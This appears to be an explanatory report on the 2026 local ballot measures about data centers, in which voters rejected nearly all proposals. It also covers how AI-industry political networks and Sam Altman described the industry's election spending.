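They did not all ask the same thing. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), an online tracker, included these kinds of question:

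- bans on data centers, and caps on how many megawatts of power they may use
- referendums on rezoning land for a data center
- votes on agreements between a local government and a developer
- rules requiring voters' approval, written to stop a data center
- advisory questions asking whether to allow data centers

A "no" vote could mean opposition to data centers in one town and support for them in another, depending on the question. Redbud counted a "no" as a vote to restrict data centers if the question asked whether the council should approve them, and a "yes" if it proposed a ban.

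The ballot measures also differ in legal effect. Advisory questions let residents express a preference but do not bind officials. A rezoning referendum may stop one project and leave the developer free to look for another site nearby. Mahoney's statement that voters outside Harwood had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities is too sweeping if the count includes advisory questions.

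#### Why was the result so lopsided?

Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters across the measures rejected data centers. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) cites concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door.

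The count of 40 out of 41 is a poor estimate of how often Americans in general would reject a data center, because these places were not a random sample of the country. Citizens started more than half of the measures, and residents are most likely to collect signatures where a project has already angered them. The count also gives a village the same weight as a city.

In the August polls, between 64 and about 75 percent of people who took a side opposed a data center near them. Opposition in the local votes was slightly higher, at 77 percent, among people whose decision could have real consequences and who had probably heard some of the arguments. The industry had hoped that people would become more willing to accept data centers once they learned about the jobs and tax revenue, but that evidently did not happen in most of these towns.

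The ballot measures are also a better test of Build American AI's campaign than the races for Congress, because people were voting on data centers and not on parties or candidates. The nonprofit had started its campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. All three states had local measures on data centers, and data centers lost every one. Any effect the ads had was too small to win a local vote, but without earlier votes for comparison, the defeats can't show that the ads had no effect.

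### What the networks and Sam Altman said

Public First's rival lost the general-election race on which it had spent the most, and Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. But Public First had spent little on the general election itself, and several Republicans it had backed also lost. It could more fairly claim that public opinion had moved towards its position.

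Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions shortly before the vote. The morning after the vote, White predicted that the industry would give a very different account from hers, citing how many of its candidates had won.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already been gloomier, saying in a Politico interview published in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, he argued that political spending would not make the public feel better about AI and that many people in the industry would not listen to criticism. He said he no longer gave to political candidates.

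The conservative site Townhall covered Altman's remark in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026). Altman spoke a month before the vote, so he was not judging the results. He was also talking about public opinion, while Leading the Future's super PACs were mainly trying to elect friendly lawmakers, which they could do even if people came to like AI less. Altman also had a reason to distance himself from the spending, because Brockman's donations had caused months of trouble at OpenAI.

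The network had about $20 million left after the election, roughly two fifths of what it had at the start of 2026. That was enough to stay open and begin another campaign, but much less than Fairshake kept between elections. Build American AI still planned a campaign for the 2027 state sessions, aimed at legislators who had just seen the industry lose 40 local votes.
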